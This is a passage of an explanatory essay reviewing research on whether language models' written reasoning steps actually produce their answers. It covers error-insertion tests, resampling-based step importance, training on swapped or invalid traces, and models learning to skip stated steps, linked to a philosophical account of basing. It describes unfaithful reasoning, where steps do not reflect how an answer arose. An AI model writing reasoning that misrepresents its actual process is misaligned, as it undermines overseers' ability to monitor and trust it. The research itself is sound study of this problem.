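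Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the kind of error. The kind of error may still matter, since on multistep arithmetic Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements in words.

The automatic labels are also imperfect. Two people checked 500 of the continuations. In a random sample from the hard reasoning tasks, they judged that Gemma had followed the error 24% of the time, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their rates were 15% for academic subjects and 0% for grade-school math, so the three kinds of task stayed in the same order. The labels are much less reliable for distinguishing between ignoring an error and correcting it, because the results changed drastically when the researchers reworded their instructions to the labeling model.

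A model's answer to an easy question may stay the same after someone alters a written step, even if the original step produced that answer. The model might use the step when it is intact and recompute the result when it has been spoiled, as a person adding up a bill would if she saw that someone had changed one of her subtotals. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the written steps played no part in producing it.

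The edits are also unlike anything the models would normally write. Jia and Mu acknowledge this, and argue that models increasingly have to deal with text they didn't write, such as search results or another program's output. The test is therefore useful for predicting how a model will respond to a planted error, but less useful for predicting how it will respond to its own mistakes, because it may treat an abrupt false statement differently from one its own reasoning led up to.

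### Measuring importance without editing

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid artificial text by leaving the chain as it is. They stop the model just before a step and have it finish the problem 50 times, then do the same from just after the step. The step's importance is the difference it makes to the probability of the answer that the model originally gave:

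importance of a step = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before it)

In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check did not change the probability. The second found a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. A reader would have struggled to predict which check would matter.

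Du and colleagues tested whether other models could identify the consequential steps in a response. They took 30 problems from each of six math benchmarks and collected ten responses to each problem from three small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if they could be 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in the smallest model's responses to the test problems met this standard. Models that only read the responses were poor at picking out these steps, so the researchers also trained models to do it.

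They then looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained model ranked highest. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in responses with right answers. Because the measurements are noisy, even a very good ranking would have scored only about 61% for wrong answers and 72% for right ones. At least among their most confident choices, the trained models were therefore nearly as good as possible at finding the steps that led to a wrong answer, but bad at finding those that led to a right one. Part of the difference may be that wrong answers often came from a sudden last step, which is easy to spot.

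Du and colleagues used the same method to study the effect of hints. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked whether each author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when it was given a hint about the answer. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote anything, so the model could openly mention the hint in a step that had no effect on the answer.

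A step can be unimportant in this sense and still be necessary. Suppose a model is evaluating whether a complicated logical expression is true, and can reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that evaluates one part of the expression has an importance of zero, because the model was already going to reach the right answer. But the answer may still depend on that step, since a different result there could have made the final answer wrong. Du and colleagues accept this consequence. Their measure identifies which steps made the answer more likely, while inserting an error tests what would happen if a step were different.

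### Consistent steps and causal steps

Steps that fit together perfectly might still have nothing to do with the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define the difference precisely for a very simple task. They trained small models from scratch to solve problems like this one:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the problem, the second is the only reasoning step, and the third is the answer. The answer is 96 rather than −1 because the arithmetic uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around, as hours do on a clock.

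A chain is consistent if the step correctly simplifies the problem and the answer is the value of the step. Two models could write exactly this chain in different ways. Let A(*p*, *s*) be the answer that a model gives after problem *p* and step *s*. In slightly simplified form, the definitions are:

- A model reasons *stepwise* if A(*p*, *s*) is the value of *s*, for every *p* and *s*.
- A model *skips the step* if A(*p*, *s*) is the value of *p*, for every *p* and *s*.

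When the chain is consistent, *p* and *s* have the same value, so a reader can't tell them apart. If the experimenter changes the step to 30 − 19, the values differ, and a model that uses the step will answer 11 while one that skips it will still answer 96.

Wang and colleagues put random errors into the training examples to see whether models would reason stepwise or skip the written step. With few errors in the steps, the models learned to reason stepwise. Above a certain error level, the models increasingly skipped the step. In one experiment, 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contained errors. The model first reasoned stepwise, then its predictions became uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and eventually it skipped the step. Skipping the step made its answers more accurate because the problem was a better guide to the answer.

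The researchers think models start out working step by step because one operation is simpler to work out than two. In support of this, when the problems contained an extra operation, it took more errors in the steps before the models began to skip them. Large language models learn from far messier material, so the experiment shows how skipping *can* arise but doesn't show how often it does.

Wang and colleagues require perfectly faithful reasoning to proceed in steps that are correct. Barez and colleagues' definition doesn't require the steps to be correct, so it can count an accurate report of bad reasoning as faithful.

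### Invalid examples in the prompt

If a model's answers depend on its steps, we might expect invalid steps to make the answers worse. A common way to get a chain of thought from a model is to put a few worked examples before the question. The earliest experiments changed these examples, not the steps the model wrote. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reported that models did surprisingly well even when the reasoning in the examples was invalid.

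Critics objected that the tasks had been few and easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on 23 harder tasks in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), using Codex, an early OpenAI model. They wrote three invalid examples for each task, including one in which "not not True" means "not True" because English doesn't permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did best with valid examples, slightly worse with invalid ones, and worst with no reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the supposedly valid examples for three of the tasks, such as multiplying −61 by −3 and getting 123.

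This doesn't show that Codex could reach right answers by invalid steps of its own. All the invalid examples ended in correct answers, and they still showed the model how to lay out its work. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that models' reasoning looked much the same after invalid examples as after valid ones. A student may likewise learn from a badly worked example to write out her steps, and then write good ones.

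### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search program had taken to explore it, and a correct path. For some models, the researchers swapped the records, so that each maze came with the steps for a different maze.

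A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of mazes without loops. A model trained on the right records solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped records solved 83.3%. The last model never wrote a valid record. Its steps were useless as an explanation, but it solved far more mazes than the model that wrote no steps.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried the same thing with artificial grade-school math problems. Their study isn't an independent replication, because two of them had also worked on the maze experiment, but it adds an important qualification. The table compares the percentages of correct answers in the two studies.

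| Test problems | Trained on the right steps | Trained on swapped steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes that can have loops | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Math, up to 15 operations | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Math, exactly 15 operations | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Math, 20 operations (longer than any in training) | 83.3% | 16.5% |

Always answering zero would have been right on about 15% of the math problems. The model with swapped steps did hardly better than that on long problems, although it solved nearly all those with four operations or fewer. A plausible explanation is that models can solve short problems without using what they write, but need correct intermediate results for long ones. It is less clear why swapped records worked so well for mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records help because they are consistent with each other, not because they are correct.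 In support of this, swapping only some of the records made a model less accurate than swapping all of them.

A model trained only on valid steps can also write invalid ones. On the hardest math problems, 31.6% of one such model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Over half of these invalid chains used the wrong quantities but had no mistakes in format or arithmetic. In an example from Puduppully and colleagues, a solution should add the number of a manatee's salivary glands to another number to find how many organs it has. A chain might instead add the number of manatees in a salt marsh and still get the right total, because both numbers are 21. Like Ana's inference when she holds ticket 24, this chain reaches a true conclusion by a step that doesn't follow.

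Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may have reasoned well internally but described that reasoning badly, and that their experiments don't measure whether the written steps produced the answers. Similarly, the swapped records show that a model can get right answers while writing irrelevant steps, but they don't show that a model ignores relevant steps when it writes them.

Most recent reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for right answers. This doesn't necessarily improve their steps. In the maze experiment, reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes that can have loops, but the share of its correct answers with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

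In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also undo the harm from bad examples. They first trained a small model to imitate worked solutions to grade-school math problems. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 43.61% of problems after training on correct solutions, but an average of 13.80% after training on solutions that each contained an error. After reinforcement learning, both figures rose to about 60%.

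The first drop shows that bad examples, unlike the swapped maze records, can do real harm. But the bad examples had wrong steps, wrong final answers, or both, so the average doesn't show how much of the harm came from the steps. Reinforcement learning worked even better after the model had seen just eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The model then solved 69.30%, compared with 35.00% when it had seen no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach a model how to set out its reasoning, and that it learns to reason from the rewards. If so, the quality of the reasoning a model once imitated may be poor evidence about the reasoning behind its answers now.

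### Comparison with basing

These experiments resemble the test in McCain's account of basing, which is whether intervening on a reason could change a belief while the other relevant causes stay fixed. The comparison is only an analogy, because McCain's account is about beliefs, which models may not have.

The analogy is closest for Wang and colleagues' arithmetic tests, where they change the only reasoning step, keep the problem the same, and look at the answer. But when Jia and Mu insert an error, they let the model rewrite everything that follows, so the answer may change only because a later step did. McCain's test for a direct cause would keep the later steps fixed, and a model might then copy its answer from the last line. The earlier steps would seem to play no part in producing the answer, even in a long calculation where each result depended on the one before. Sally's chain of inferences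 raised the same problem for McCain.

McCain's test deals better with cases where a backup cause would have produced the same answer. Suppose the false ticket rule produces a model's "yes", but the model would have guessed "yes" from the wording of the question if the rule had been missing. Editing the rule doesn't change the answer, so the rule seems not to have produced it. If we have to keep the other causes as they actually were, we also have to prevent the guess, and then the rule does make a difference. Experimenters can't prevent the guess by editing text. They might be able to do it by changing activations, but they would first have to find the part of the model that guesses.

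Deviant causes are a problem for both. Editing a sentence might disrupt a model and change its answer by accident, much as Wilt's belief about lettuce caused a belief about football. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane exclude most of these accidents by counting only answers they predicted from the content of the changed step. A similar condition would help McCain with the Wilt case, because the belief that the lettuce has wilted gives us no reason to predict that the Patriots will win twelve games.

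Even if an edit has exactly the predicted effect, it doesn't show that the original step was a good reason for the answer. If correcting the ticket rule changes a model's answer from "yes" to "can't tell", the "yes" probably depended on the original rule, which was false.
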